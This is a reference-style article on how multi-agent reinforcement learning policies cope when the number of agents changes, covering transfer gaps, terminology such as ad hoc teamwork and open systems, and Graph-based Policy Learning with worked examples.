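# Robustness of multi-agent learning to changes in the number of agents

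## Why a change in the number of agents is a problem for learned policies

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several decision-makers, or agents, learn by trial and error how to act in a shared environment. Its applications include warehouse robots, autonomous driving, electronic markets and video games. Researchers usually train and run the agents in groups of the same fixed size. In practice, the number of agents can change. Robots break down, or a warehouse buys more of them. *Population-size-Aware Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Games* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a taxi fleet with several hundred cars at rush hour and a handful at midnight. Behaviour that works among four agents may work badly among three or sixteen. Research on robustness to the number of agents examines when and why this happens, and how far training methods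 and network designs can prevent it.

### Agents, policies and returns

The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) explains the field with a small foraging task. Three robots, the agents, move about a grid and collect items. Each robot and each item has a skill level, and robots standing next to an item can pick it up if their levels add up to at least the item's level. The *state* is a full description of the environment at one moment, including where the robots and items are and which items remain. At every step each agent receives an *observation*, which may be all or part of the state, and chooses one of six *actions* (move in one of four directions, collect, or do nothing). The agents' actions together form the *joint action*, which moves the environment into a new state, and each agent receives a *reward*, a number such as +1 for an item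 collected.

An agent's *policy* is the rule that maps what it observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. An *episode* is one run of the task from start to finish, and the *return* is the sum of rewards over an episode, often with later rewards discounted. During *training*, the learning algorithm adjusts the policies to raise the return. During *execution*, the agents act on the policies they have. The number of agents, or *population size* N, may differ between training and execution.

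In a cooperative task all agents receive the same reward, so there is one return to maximise. In a competitive task such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss. Many tasks are a mixture. For example, if each foraging robot earns reward only for items it helped to collect, the robots will compete for some items and need each other's help with the rest. When rewards differ, "the best policy" is not well defined, because each agent's return depends on what the others do. The usual target is then a Nash equilibrium, which Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019) define in their survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* as a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing only its own policy.

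Much research on cooperative multi-agent learning uses the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by its agents, its states, each agent's possible actions and observations, the probabilities that govern how states and observations follow from actions, the shared reward, and the episode length or discount factor. A solution gives each agent a policy that depends only on that agent's own past observations and actions. The model fixes the set of agents, so a solution for ten agents contains ten policies and none for an eleventh.

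### Where the number of agents enters the network

The most direct way to control a team is to treat it as one large agent. A single network takes the concatenated observations of all the agents and outputs a joint action. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) includes a pursuit task in which three predators chase one prey and each predator observes 16 numbers. A central network for this team has 48 inputs, and its first layer has weights only for those. A fourth predator adds at least 16 more numbers, for which no weights exist. It also lengthens the other three observations, since each lists the relative positions and velocities of all the other agents.

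The output side grows faster than the input side. Each predator has five actions (moving in one of four directions or staying put), so ten predators have 5<sup>10</sup> = 9,765,625 joint actions and eleven have 48,828,125. A network with one output per joint action therefore needs five times as many outputs when one predator is added. In the foraging task, where each robot has six actions, going from three robots to five raises the number of joint actions from 216 to 7,776. Albrecht and colleagues note that this growth occurs because each new agent brings its own controls. If engineers divide the 1,000 control variables of one power plant among more agents, the number of joint actions stays the same.

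The number of possible combinations of agents' policies also grows exponentially with the number of agents. By Amato's count, an agent with two actions and two possible observations has 128 deterministic policies over three steps. Two such agents have 16,384 pairs of policies to search through, and three have more than two million triples.

Most methods therefore use central information only during training. Each agent's policy takes only that agent's observations as input and chooses among that agent's few actions. A *centralised critic*, a value network with access to all agents' information, helps train these policies but is not needed to run them. A critic with a fixed input length therefore doesn't stop the policies from running with one more agent, but it is an obstacle to training them further.

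The size of an agent's individual observation can still depend on the number of agents, N. Takahagi, Motokawa and Sugawara (2026), in *Post-Training Policy Replication...*, study a game in which agents collect objects on a grid. In the older design, each agent received a 7 × 7 window of its surroundings in N + 2 layers: one for each agent's position, one for obstacles and one for objects. That makes 294 numbers for a team of four and 343 for a team of five, so every change of team size required training again from scratch. The new design merges the other agents into a single layer, which gives 147 numbers at any team size, but an agent can no longer tell its teammates apart. With four agents, both designs converged to almost the same reward.

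Changing the network's design can fix the first cause of failure, a network with no place for another agent. Takahagi and colleagues themselves warn that an input of the right shape does not guarantee coordination at a new team size. The second cause is that the best behaviour may depend on N, and no change of input format removes that dependence.

### A game with one bit

A game from Wang and colleagues isolates this second cause. Each of M agents picks 0 or 1 without communicating, and the team wins if exactly one agent picks 1. The same problem arises whenever only one agent should act, as when several robots wait at a narrow door. If all agents run copies of one policy (*parameter sharing*), the policy is a single number p, the probability of picking 1, and a team of any size can use it.

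A particular agent is the only one to pick 1 with probability p(1 − p)<sup>M−1</sup>, and there are M candidates for that role, so the chance of winning is

W<sub>M</sub>(p) = M p (1 − p)<sup>M−1</sup>.

The derivative of the chance of winning is M(1 − p)<sup>M−2</sup>(1 − Mp), which is positive below p = 1/M and negative above it. The best p is therefore 1/M, and the best chance of winning is (1 − 1/M)<sup>M−1</sup>. A team of three learns p = 1/3 and wins with probability 4/9. If a fourth agent joins and everyone keeps p = 1/3, the chance is 32/81, about 0.395, compared with 27/64, about 0.422, for p = 1/4. With ten agents, p = 1/3 produces more than three 1s on average, and the team wins only about 9% of the time.

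| Agents M | Chance of winning with p = 1/3 | Best chance (p = 1/M) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.500 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.395 | 0.422 | 0.027 |
| 6 | 0.263 | 0.402 | 0.139 |
| 10 | 0.087 | 0.387 | 0.301 |

The last column is the *transfer gap*: the best return at the new size minus the return of the old policy there. If J<sub>N′</sub>(π) is the return when N′ agents run the policy π, and π<sub>N</sub> is the policy from training with N agents, the gap is

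max<sub>π</sub> J<sub>N′</sub>(π) − J<sub>N′</sub>(π<sub>N</sub>).

This differs from the fall in return. When the number of agents rises from three to ten, the chance of winning falls by 0.358, but 0.057 of that fall is unavoidable because the game is harder for ten agents. When the number drops from three to two, the return does not fall, but the policy is no longer the best one, because a pair that switched to p = 1/2 would win half its games.

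Training on several sizes at once reduces the gap but does not eliminate it. If half the training games have three agents and half have ten, and the policy has no access to M, the best single value is p ≈ 0.15. It wins 0.325 of the games with three agents and 0.347 of those with ten, below the best possible rate at each size. A policy with M as an input could play 1/M and reach the best possible rate at both sizes.

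The gap also depends on which policies count as candidates for "best". If the agents can hold fixed roles, one of them always picks 1, the others always pick 0, and the team wins every time. Such a team can take on any number of newcomers who pick 0. It loses every game once the agent who picks 1 leaves, and also if the newcomer happens to be a copy of that agent. (Wang and colleagues use the game for a related point, about a learner that controls two of the three agents.)

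### Measuring the gap

Outside toy games, nobody knows the best return at the new size, so experimenters estimate it by training a fresh team there. The estimate can be poor. Takahagi and colleagues trained four agents for 30,000 episodes, copied one agent's policy to every member of teams of three, four and five, and compared these with teams trained from scratch at each size. With five agents, the copies earned 140.3 per episode against 145.6, or 3.6% less. With four agents, the original size, the copies earned 7.1% less, presumably because one policy had replaced four specialised ones. With three agents, the copies earned 12.6% more, 116.1 against 103.1.

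A true transfer gap cannot be negative, so the team of three trained from scratch was still some way from its best after only 10,000 episodes. When the experimenters resumed training from a copied policy, teams of three reached a reward of 133.3 and teams of five reached 161.4. Without further training, the copied policies scored about 13% below those rewards at both sizes, a worse result than in the headline comparison. Part of that shortfall is unrelated to team size, because the further training started from the best of the four source policies, while the scores for the copies are averaged over all four. For teams of six and eight, the experimenters reported only maps of where the agents collected objects, not rewards.

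Larger changes in the number of agents reduce performance more. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) trains policies with four robots and tests them with more. A policy trained with the PPO algorithm keeps a high success rate up to eight robots, declines steeply beyond ten and fails at eighteen. Another, trained with IMPALA, fails at sixteen. Part of the decline may come from the task itself, because more robots get in each other's way under any policy.

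Crowding also produces observations that never occurred in training. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) reports tests in which policies trained with three agents faced more agents and obstacles on a map of the same size. All the comparison methods failed to stay safe as the number of agents grew. The proposed method, which builds safety constraints into the control of the agents, stayed safe, so crowding does not inevitably cause this failure.

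When agents have separate interests, there is no common return, so the gap must be measured differently. Li and colleagues add up the most each agent could gain by changing only its own policy. This total is zero at a Nash equilibrium. They point out that an equilibrium policy for N agents can do arbitrarily badly by this measure at another size N′. The basic form of policy in their games takes only the agent's own state and the time as input, so the input fits any N and the first cause of failure is absent. In their taxi-matching task, a policy from one fleet size still did badly at others, as did a single policy trained on data from many fleet sizes, much like the compromise p in the one-bit game.

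### Four kinds of change

In all the cases so far, the number of agents changes between training and execution but stays constant within each episode. Running a policy with a new number of agents and no further training is called *zero-shot transfer*. This kind of change is the easiest to test because it only requires a new simulator setting.

The number of agents can also change during an episode. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) distinguishes closed systems, in which all agents start together and their number stays constant, from open ones, in which agents may come and go at any time, possibly without notifying the others. Almost all the work it covered assumed closed systems. *TANDEM* (Saleh Abadi, Eck and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the Dec-POMDP in which only some members of a larger population are active at each step, and the active group changes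 during the episode. For instance, a firefighter drops out when the suppressant runs out. In a repeated one-bit game, the players would have to notice such a departure, perhaps only from the pattern of wins and losses, before they could adjust p.

Departures also complicate learning. An agent that sacrifices itself so that its team can win later is no longer there to receive the reward, so an algorithm that learns from each agent's own experience has trouble crediting the sacrifice. *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) named this problem "posthumous credit assignment".

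A third possibility is that agents arrive or leave during learning, while everyone's policy is still changing. Each learner's environment is already changing, because it includes other agents that are also learning. A newcomer adds another source of change, and it usually knows little. If three agents have settled on p = 1/3 and a fourth arrives who picks at random with p = 1/2, the chance of winning is 10/27, about 0.370, against 0.395 had the fourth been a copy of the others. The three then keep learning from games that the newcomer's random choices have distorted. *Bandit Learning in General Open Multi-agent Systems* (2026) makes the same point for bandit problems, in which agents choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. An arriving agent brings more uncertainty into the learning process when its prior information is less accurate. *Networked Communication for Decentralised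 Agents in Mean-Field Games* (2023) studies arrivals during learning in mean-field games, which approximate games among very many interchangeable agents.

Finally, agents can change their number by choice. *Latent Interactive A2C for Improved RL in Open Many-Agent Systems* (He, Doshi and Banerjee, 2023) simulates a business in which employees can work for themselves, for the group or for a balance of the two, and can also resign. A manager can hire, at a cost, or fire the most recent recruit. The firefighters in *TANDEM* cannot choose to leave, because the model has no action for it. Changes by choice can overlap with the other kinds, since an employee can resign in the middle of an episode. When agents can make these choices, their policies help determine N, and a manager who hires too many people has made a bad decision about N. A transfer gap computed for a given N does not measure that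 mistake.

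## Ad hoc teamwork, open agent systems, scalability and generalisation: what each name covers

Researchers have no single name for robustness to a changing number of agents, N. In *Networked Communication for Decentralised Agents in Mean-Field Games*, Patrick Benjamin and Alessandro Abate list four that papers sometimes use: "ad-hoc teaming", "open-agent systems", "scalability" and "generalisation". They add that such work is more common in multi-agent reinforcement learning than in mean-field games, but they cite only two papers for the first field and one for the second, so this is an impression rather than a count. The four names are not interchangeable, and each also covers situations in which N stays the same, so you can't tell from a paper's label whether the number of agents changed in its experiments.

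### Ad hoc teamwork

In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) challenged the field to build an agent that can cooperate with teammates it has never met. Their first example is a bicycle accident in a foreign park. The bystanders have the same goal but do not know who has a phone or first aid training, and they may not share a language. Rescue robots from different countries could face the same difficulty at an earthquake site.

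The challenge comes with a test for comparing two candidate agents. The tester starts with a pool of agents, each of which belongs to at least one team that can reach a minimum average score. In every round, the tester picks a task, draws a team of two or more that reaches the minimum, and removes one member at random. Each candidate in turn fills the gap and performs the task with the rest of the team. The candidate with the higher total score over many rounds is the better ad hoc teammate. Substitution doesn't change the size of the team. Team sizes may differ between rounds, but no agent joins or leaves during a task.

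The difficulty is who the teammates are, which matters even at constant N, as the one-bit game shows. Suppose a newcomer joins two agents who each pick 1 with probability q. The team wins with probability (1 − q)<sup>2</sup> if the newcomer picks 1 and 2q(1 − q) if it picks 0, so picking 1 is better when q is below 1/3 and picking 0 is better when q is above it. At q = 0.1 the newcomer should pick 1, and the team wins 81% of the time, while at q = 0.5 it should pick 0, and the team wins half the time. N is three in both teams, so a policy could not choose the right action from N alone.

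Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, define ad hoc teamwork by three assumptions. The learning agent has had no chance to train with its teammates or agree on roles with them. It cannot change their policies, although its actions may influence what they do. All the agents share a common goal, though some teammates may also have aims of their own. These assumptions don't require a fixed number of teammates. Mirsky and colleagues treat a changing number as an optional complication that mainly makes it harder to model the teammates and adapt to them. Graph-based Policy Learning is one method that suits this open version of the problem.

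The same survey covers *zero-shot coordination*, a special case in which all agents have identical rewards and the test partners come from a separately trained population. The number of partners may well be the same as in training, so zero-shot coordination is different from zero-shot transfer to a new N.

### Open agent systems

The word "open" came from software design. Shehory (2001), in *Software architecture attributes of multi-agent systems*, studied multi-agent systems as a style of software architecture. According to Chandrasekaran, Eck and colleagues, in *Individual Planning in Open and Typed Agent Systems*, Shehory used openness to mean the ability to introduce agents beyond the system's original ones. The definition does not involve learning or agents leaving.

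Jamroga and colleagues, in *Modularity and Openness in Modeling Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), included departures in openness and treated it as a matter of degree. In their view, agents should be able to join and leave without a redesign of the rest of the system, but perfectly open systems are rare. A server that sends personalised information to its clients, for example, has to add each new client to its distribution lists. They measured openness by the complexity of the smallest change needed to add or remove an agent. On this measure, the merged-layer network of Takahagi and colleagues is far more open than the older design, which needed training from scratch for every new team size.

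Other researchers defined the degree of openness as the rate at which agents and tasks come and go. A warehouse whose robots fail every hour is very open by this definition, but it scores badly on the measure of Jamroga and colleagues if its controller needs retraining after each failure. For a learned policy, the rate describes how hard the test is, and the effort needed to adapt to a change describes how well the system copes with it.

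The current scheme comes from Eck, Soh and Doshi (2023), in *Decision Making in Open Multiagent Systems*, and has three categories. In *agent openness* the set of agents changes, as when a firefighting robot leaves to refill its tank. In *task openness* the set of tasks changes, as when a company's staff must take on different work because the market shifts. In *type openness* the same agents stay but their capabilities change, so a system can be open while N is constant. Saleh Abadi, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *PLATO*, call type openness "frame openness". They judge that agent openness has received the most attention and that methods rarely handle changing agents and changing tasks together.

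Formal models of agent openness differ on whether new agents can join. Chandrasekaran and colleagues let firefighting units leave and return but exclude new ones, which is almost the reverse of Shehory's definition. The *TANDEM* model of Saleh Abadi and colleagues also has a fixed population. *PLATO* has no fixed list of agents and no upper limit on the number of agents or tasks. Results for models with a fixed list therefore cover agents leaving and returning, but not the arrival of an agent that wasn't on the list.

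Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe ad hoc cooperation as just one characteristic of an open system and set it aside to concentrate on agents leaving and returning. Mirsky and colleagues instead describe openness as one variation of ad hoc teamwork. Each field treats the other's central problem as optional, which may be part of why the names get mixed up.

### Two meanings of scalability

The review *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teams* (2022) points out that scalability covers both algorithms that can train large teams and policies that still work in a smaller or larger team than the one they were trained in. This section calls these *scalable training* and *scalable policies*. Scalable training concerns the resources needed for training as N grows, and N need not change between training and execution. A scalable policy has a small transfer gap.

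Pezzetti, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much training teams of 2 to 128 agents need. In their task, N agents must reach N targets on a grid where random noise sometimes replaces the chosen move. They enlarged the grid along with N to keep the density of targets about the same. For each method, they counted the interactions with the environment needed to reach success rates between 70% and 99%, with a limit of two billion.

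The comparison method, MAPPO, trains the agents together with a centralised critic. With eight agents, it did not reach a 70% success rate within the limit. The proposed method, SALT, first learns how a single agent should travel to a given target and what the trip costs. It then assigns agents to targets to minimise the total expected cost. With PPO as its learner, SALT reached 99% for every team size up to 128 and needed up to 480 times fewer interactions than MAPPO for the same success rate.

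The training SALT needs does not grow with the number of agents, because its network never takes more than one agent and one target as input. This is possible because the agents do not affect each other's movements and the team's goal amounts to matching agents with targets. Pezzetti and colleagues say that their theory does not cover collisions or strong interactions, although they also prove that weak interactions reduce performance only to a limited extent. Coordination still requires an exact assignment at every time step of execution, and the number of steps in each assignment is proportional to N<sup>3</sup>, where N is the number of agents, so 128 agents need 4,096 times as many steps as eight. This takes little computing time at this scale, but it requires a central coordinator that has every agent's position.

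The same paper also tests a scalable policy. On a model of the road network of southern Manhattan, with 2,087 intersections, SALT trained with 20 vehicles and then ran without retraining on fleets of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 100. The baseline was a fixed heuristic that assigns vehicles once and sends each along its nominally shortest route, ignoring traffic lights. Compared with this baseline, SALT's median saving in travel time was 14.8% for one vehicle and 21.3% for 100. The policy remained useful at new sizes, but these figures do not measure a transfer gap, because they do not compare it with a policy trained on 100 vehicles.

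Researchers often pursue scalable policies because training becomes impractical as teams grow. In the game used by Takahagi and colleagues, each agent gets one of several settings at the start of an episode. With five settings, a team of N agents has 5<sup>N</sup> possible combinations, which is 3,125 for five agents and 15,625 for six. Takahagi and colleagues copy a trained policy to other team sizes because they consider it impractical to repeat training at every size.

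A method can both scale and generalise to different numbers of agents. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) trains one policy for each of two building types, in 26.7 minutes in total, and runs them in systems of 7 to 1,000 agents. Training time does not depend on the number of agents, N, because the number of policies is fixed. The paper also argues that methods with a centralised critic must be retrained whenever N changes. This claim is too strong, because the old policies can still run without the critic.

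### Generalisation

In machine learning generally, generalisation means doing well on cases that were not in the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the word for performance on unseen tasks. Its models learn from recorded data, and their zero-shot performance on new tasks rose 3.2-fold on average as the number of training tasks grew. The size of the dataset mattered much less.

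*Evaluating Generalization and Transfer Capacity of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also uses "generalisation" for changes in the number of agents. The experiments train teams at several sizes and test each trained model at other sizes, so generalisation here means the same thing as having a scalable policy. The experiments showed that an environment can have a "sweet spot", a training size that gives the best test results, which may differ from the size at which the agents will eventually run. For large teams, training with fewer agents and transferring the policy can be more efficient than training at full size. The two meanings of scalability trade off here, since a small transfer gap may be acceptable if training takes much less computation.

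### "Ad-hoc teaming" is not ad hoc teamwork

"Ad-hoc teaming", the first name on Benjamin and Abate's list, is easy to misread. Wu and colleagues introduced it as a test for mean-field games in *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and kept it in *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games with Common Noise* (2025). They took the name from ad hoc networks in telecommunication, which devices form spontaneously without central control or a planned layout. A group of newcomers joins 500 agents that are already spreading out across a map. All the agents run the same policy, which takes their current distribution as an input. The test is whether this policy can absorb the disturbance.

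In ad hoc teamwork, by contrast, the newcomer does not know how its teammates behave. Stone and colleagues test agents with different policies without changing the number of agents, whereas Wu and colleagues change the number and keep the policy the same, so success in one test is not evidence of success in the other. Mirsky and colleagues list "ad hoc teaming" as a separate problem in which, for example, a manager assigns subtasks to self-interested agents and pays them to cooperate.

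### Five cases

*Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "scalability" only for efficiency as the number of agents grows. For claims about adaptability, it proposes asking which assumption changes, what the test evaluates and what kind of response the test permits. The table below applies the first question to five cases. In the first four, five robots have always trained together, and in the last, 500 agents have trained with one shared policy. No agents train further after the change.

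| Case | Number of agents | Ad hoc teamwork | Open agent system | Scalable policy | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five copies of a policy train, eight run | 5 → 8, before the task starts | No | No | Yes | Yes, to a new number |
| One of five robots breaks down mid-task | 5 → 4, during the task | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, to a new number |
| Another company's robot joins mid-task | 5 → 6, during the task | Yes | Yes | Only in part | Yes, to a new number and a new partner |
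| A stranger replaces one robot | 5 throughout | Yes | Only if the swap happens while the system runs | No | Yes, to a new partner |
| A crowd doubles, and the newcomers run the same policy | 500 → 1,000, during execution | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, to a new number |

Generalisation applies in every row, so the word alone does little to distinguish the cases. The breakdown is a matter of scalability even though the team shrinks, because the 2022 review counts smaller teams as well as larger ones and mentions breakdowns. If the robot lost only its gripper and kept driving, the row would instead be a case of type openness, with N still at five.

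When another company's robot joins the five residents, they have a sixth robot to avoid and also don't know what it will do. A policy that works with six copies of itself has passed an easier test, because adding a sixth copy measures only the effect of having one more robot to avoid.

A system can be open without a change in N. If a stranger replaces one of the five agents during a task, the set of agents changes, so the system is open even though N is still five. If the swap happens between tasks, as in the test of Stone and colleagues, the set of agents is fixed within each task.

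Wu and colleagues call the case of the doubled crowd ad-hoc teaming. It also raises a difficulty specific to mean-field methods, because a policy that observes only the distribution of agents cannot detect the doubling. If 500 agents are split evenly between two rooms and 500 newcomers split the same way, the mean field stays the same.

### Robust mean-field games

The word "robust" also causes confusion, because *robust mean-field games* are an established topic. As Benjamin and Abate explain, that work deals with uncertainty in the reward function and in the transition function, which gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another. It does not consider agents that fail. Benjamin and Abate use "robustness" to mean robustness to failures in agents' learning updates and to population growth.

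*Robust Mean-Field Games with Risk Aversion and Bounded Rationality* (Jeloka, Guan and Tsiotras, 2026) uses "robust" for another kind of uncertainty. It studies populations whose starting distribution is uncertain and whose agents do not always choose the best action. In one example, people in an epidemic use a report about infections to decide whether to quarantine. Suppose there is a 99% chance that nobody is infected at the start and a 1% chance that a small group is. A policy that maximises the average reward gives almost no weight to the infected group, so the paper adds risk aversion, which gives the bad start more weight.

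In these games the uncertain quantity is a probability, a reward or a starting distribution. The number of agents cannot change because the games are defined in the limit of infinitely many agents. If a crowd doubles but keeps its proportions, the starting distribution stays the same, so a policy gains nothing from hedging against other starting distributions. A modeller could represent the larger crowd by changing the reward function, for instance by reducing each agent's share of a fixed resource, but the policy would then be robust only to the crowd sizes the modeller included.

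## One learner in a team whose size changes

In *open ad hoc teamwork*, the team can grow or shrink during the task, and the designer trains only one of its members, the *learner*. Rahman, Höpner and colleagues proposed the first algorithm for this problem in *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (2021). They assume that each teammate follows a fixed policy unknown to the learner and may enter or leave at any step without notice. One of their examples is a self-driving car, which has to adapt to the number of nearby vehicles and how their drivers behave.

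Because the teammates do not learn, the learner has a single-agent problem. It must maximise its own expected return in an environment that includes other agents, and there is no equilibrium to look for.

### The open stochastic Bayesian game

The formal model is based on the *stochastic Bayesian game*, which Stefano Albrecht and Subramanian Ramamoorthy introduced in 2013. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls that game the first comprehensive framework for ad hoc teamwork in dynamic environments with unknown teammates. Its central idea is the *type*, meaning whatever determines a teammate's behaviour, which in football might be a position and a skill level. The original game assumes a fixed set of players, so Rahman and colleagues extended it to the *open stochastic Bayesian game*. The table lists the open game's parts, using robots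 at a narrow door as an example.

| Part | What it stands for | At the door |
|---|---|---|
| 𝒩 | All agents that could ever be present | The learner and every robot that uses the building |
| S | The states | Where the robots are |
| A | The actions open to each agent | Go, wait |
| Θ | The types a teammate can have | Cautious, pushy |
| R | The learner's reward, given the state and the actions of everyone present | A gain for a passage, a loss for a collision |
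| P | The probabilities of the next state, the next set of agents present and their types | One robot leaves to recharge and a pushy one arrives |
| γ | The discount on later rewards | A passage now is worth more than one later |

The team size can vary because a joint action is defined as a set of pairs, each made up of an agent and its action, with at most one action per agent. For example, {(learner, go), (robot 2, wait)} and {(learner, go), (robot 2, wait), (robot 5, go)} are both valid joint actions, and R and P are defined for both. In the Dec-POMDP, a joint action is a list with one entry per agent, so its length is fixed.

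At each step, every agent present acts. The learner sees the state and its teammates' past actions, but never their types. It then receives its reward, and P determines the next state and which agents will be present. Arrivals and departures can therefore depend on what the agents do, for example when one robot disables another.

*A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues, 2023) lets P depend on the current types as well. Without this, the model could not guarantee that a teammate keeps its type from one step to the next, and the experiments assume that it does until it leaves. The 2023 version also makes 𝒩 a finite list. In the experiments, though, an agent that returns receives a newly drawn type, so the same place on the list may stand for teammates of different types over time.

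### Graph-based Policy Learning

Rahman and colleagues' Graph-based Policy Learning (GPL) has three trained components: one infers the teammates' types, one predicts their actions, and one estimates the value of the whole team's actions. A calculation then combines their outputs to estimate the value of each of the learner's actions.

GPL is not given the set of types, so it represents each teammate's type as a vector of numbers. An LSTM, a recurrent network that keeps a memory of earlier steps, updates this vector from the teammate's own features, such as its position, and from features of the shared state. When a teammate leaves, GPL deletes its vector. A newcomer starts with a vector of zeros, because the learner has not yet observed its behavior.

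A graph neural network predicts each teammate's next action from the type vectors. It treats agents as nodes and accepts any number of them. It assigns probability q<sub>j</sub>(a<sup>j</sup>) to teammate j choosing action a<sup>j</sup>. The network accounts for teammates' influence on each other but treats their choices at each step as independent.

The third component estimates the *joint action value*, the return the learner can expect after everyone present has taken a particular action. It adds up one term for each agent and one for each pair of agents:

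Q(s, a) = Σ<sub>j</sub> Q<sup>j</sup>(a<sup>j</sup>) + Σ<sub>{j,k}</sub> Q<sup>jk</sup>(a<sup>j</sup>, a<sup>k</sup>).

The individual term Q<sup>j</sup> is what agent j's action contributes to the learner's return, and the pairwise term Q<sup>jk</sup> is what the combination of j's and k's actions contributes. (The formula here counts each pair once, while the 2021 paper sums over ordered pairs, which only rescales the pairwise terms.) One network computes all the individual terms and another computes all the pairwise terms, so a larger team needs more terms but no more weights. Each network takes as input the type vectors of the learner and of the agent or pair concerned.

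The learner cannot use this value directly, since it has to act before it knows what the others will do. It averages over the predicted actions of its teammates. For the learner i, with j and k running over the teammates, the value of its own action a<sup>i</sup> is

Q̄(s, a<sup>i</sup>) = Q<sup>i</sup>(a<sup>i</sup>) + Σ<sub>j</sub> Σ<sub>a<sup>j</sup></sub> q<sub>j</sub>(a<sup>j</sup>) [Q<sup>j</sup>(a<sup>j</sup>) + Q<sup>ij</sup>(a<sup>i</sup>, a<sup>j</sup>)] + Σ<sub>{j,k}</sub> Σ<sub>a<sup>j</sup>, a<sup>k</sup></sub> q<sub>j</sub>(a<sup>j</sup>) q<sub>k</sub>(a<sup>k</sup>) Q<sup>jk</sup>(a<sup>j</sup>, a<sup>k</sup>).

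The learner then picks the action with the highest Q̄. Only Q<sup>i</sup> and Q<sup>ij</sup> depend on its own action, so the other terms don't affect this choice. They matter in training, because they let the network attribute part of a reward to the teammates who produced it. Ordinary Q-learning updates only the value of the learner's own action, so it would credit that action even if it had little to do with the reward.

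During training, GPL adjusts the prediction network to give higher probability to the actions that teammates took. It moves the joint action value towards r + γ max Q̄(s′, a<sup>i</sup>), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. The LSTM learns from the errors of both networks, so nobody has to label the teammates' types.

### Two teammates, then three

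Suppose that, at the door, each robot that goes adds 1 to the team's reward and each pair that goes at once subtracts 2. The individual term is 1 for "go" and 0 for "wait", and the pairwise term is −2 if both robots go and 0 otherwise. The learner has two teammates, and GPL predicts they will go with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2.

If the learner goes, it earns 1. Each teammate who also goes adds 1 but brings a penalty of 2 for colliding with the learner, a net loss of 1, so the expected loss is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Both teammates go with probability 0.02, which lowers the expected reward by another 0.04, so Q̄(go) = 1 − 0.3 − 0.04 = 0.66. If the learner waits, the teammates earn an expected 0.3 between them and lose the same 0.04, so Q̄(wait) = 0.26 and the learner should go.

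Now a third teammate arrives, and after a few steps GPL predicts that it will go with probability 0.3. The expected loss from going at the same time as teammates rises to 0.6. The terms for the three pairs of teammates now subtract 2 × (0.02 + 0.03 + 0.06) = 0.22 from the value of each action, so Q̄(go) = 1 − 0.6 − 0.22 = 0.18 and Q̄(wait) = 0.6 − 0.22 = 0.38, and the learner should wait. The new teammate added terms to the sum without changing the learner's network or its estimate of the first two teammates.

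The pairwise form also keeps the calculation small. In Wolfpack, one of the test environments, each agent has five actions, so without the split into terms GPL would have to value 125 joint actions for three agents, 3,125 for five and 1,953,125 for nine. With the split, it needs 90, 275 and 945 individual and pairwise values. This count grows with the square of the team size because each pair has its own table of values. The saving also relies on the assumption that teammates choose actions independently, which lets GPL weight each pair's table by the two teammates' separate probabilities.

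### What pairs cannot express

The one-bit game, in which the team wins if exactly one agent picks 1, looks almost the same as the door. With two agents, the terms 1 and −2 reproduce its payoffs exactly. With three, the door's terms give 3 − 6 = −3 if everyone picks 1, but the one-bit game pays 0, as it does for any failed round.

No other choice of individual and pairwise terms solves this. In any sum of such terms, the payoff for (1, 1, 1) must equal the three payoffs with two 1s, minus the three payoffs with one 1, plus the payoff with none. For the one-bit game that gives 0 − 3 + 0 = −3, but the true payoff is 0, so the sum also needs a term for all three agents together.

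The error can change the decision. With teammates who pick 1 with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the learner wins 50.4% of the games if it picks 1 and 39.8% if it picks 0, but the pairwise calculation above recommends picking 0. It recommended the right action with only the first two teammates, so the same terms can lead to a good choice in a small team and a bad one in a larger team. A trained network would probably learn different values, because it fits its terms to all the teams it is trained on and can vary them by type. Its mistakes might be smaller or occur in different cases.

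Wolfpack itself has rewards of this kind. A hunter loses 0.5 if it closes in on the prey alone, gains 4 in a pack of two and gains 6 in a pack of three. The first companion therefore adds 4.5 to the hunter's reward and the second adds 2. A sum of pairwise terms, however, would have to add the same amount for each interchangeable companion, since the hunter earns nothing if it stays away. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that the pairwise form can lower returns for certain reward functions, and suggest learning the structure of the sum instead of fixing it in advance.

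### Trained with three agents, tested with five

The 2021 experiments used three environments in which the learner sees the full state. In level-based foraging, the task from the start of this reference, agents collect three objects on an 8 × 8 grid. In Wolfpack, they hunt prey on a 10 × 10 grid. In FortAttack, the learner helps defend a fort against a team of attackers, and agents can shoot each other.

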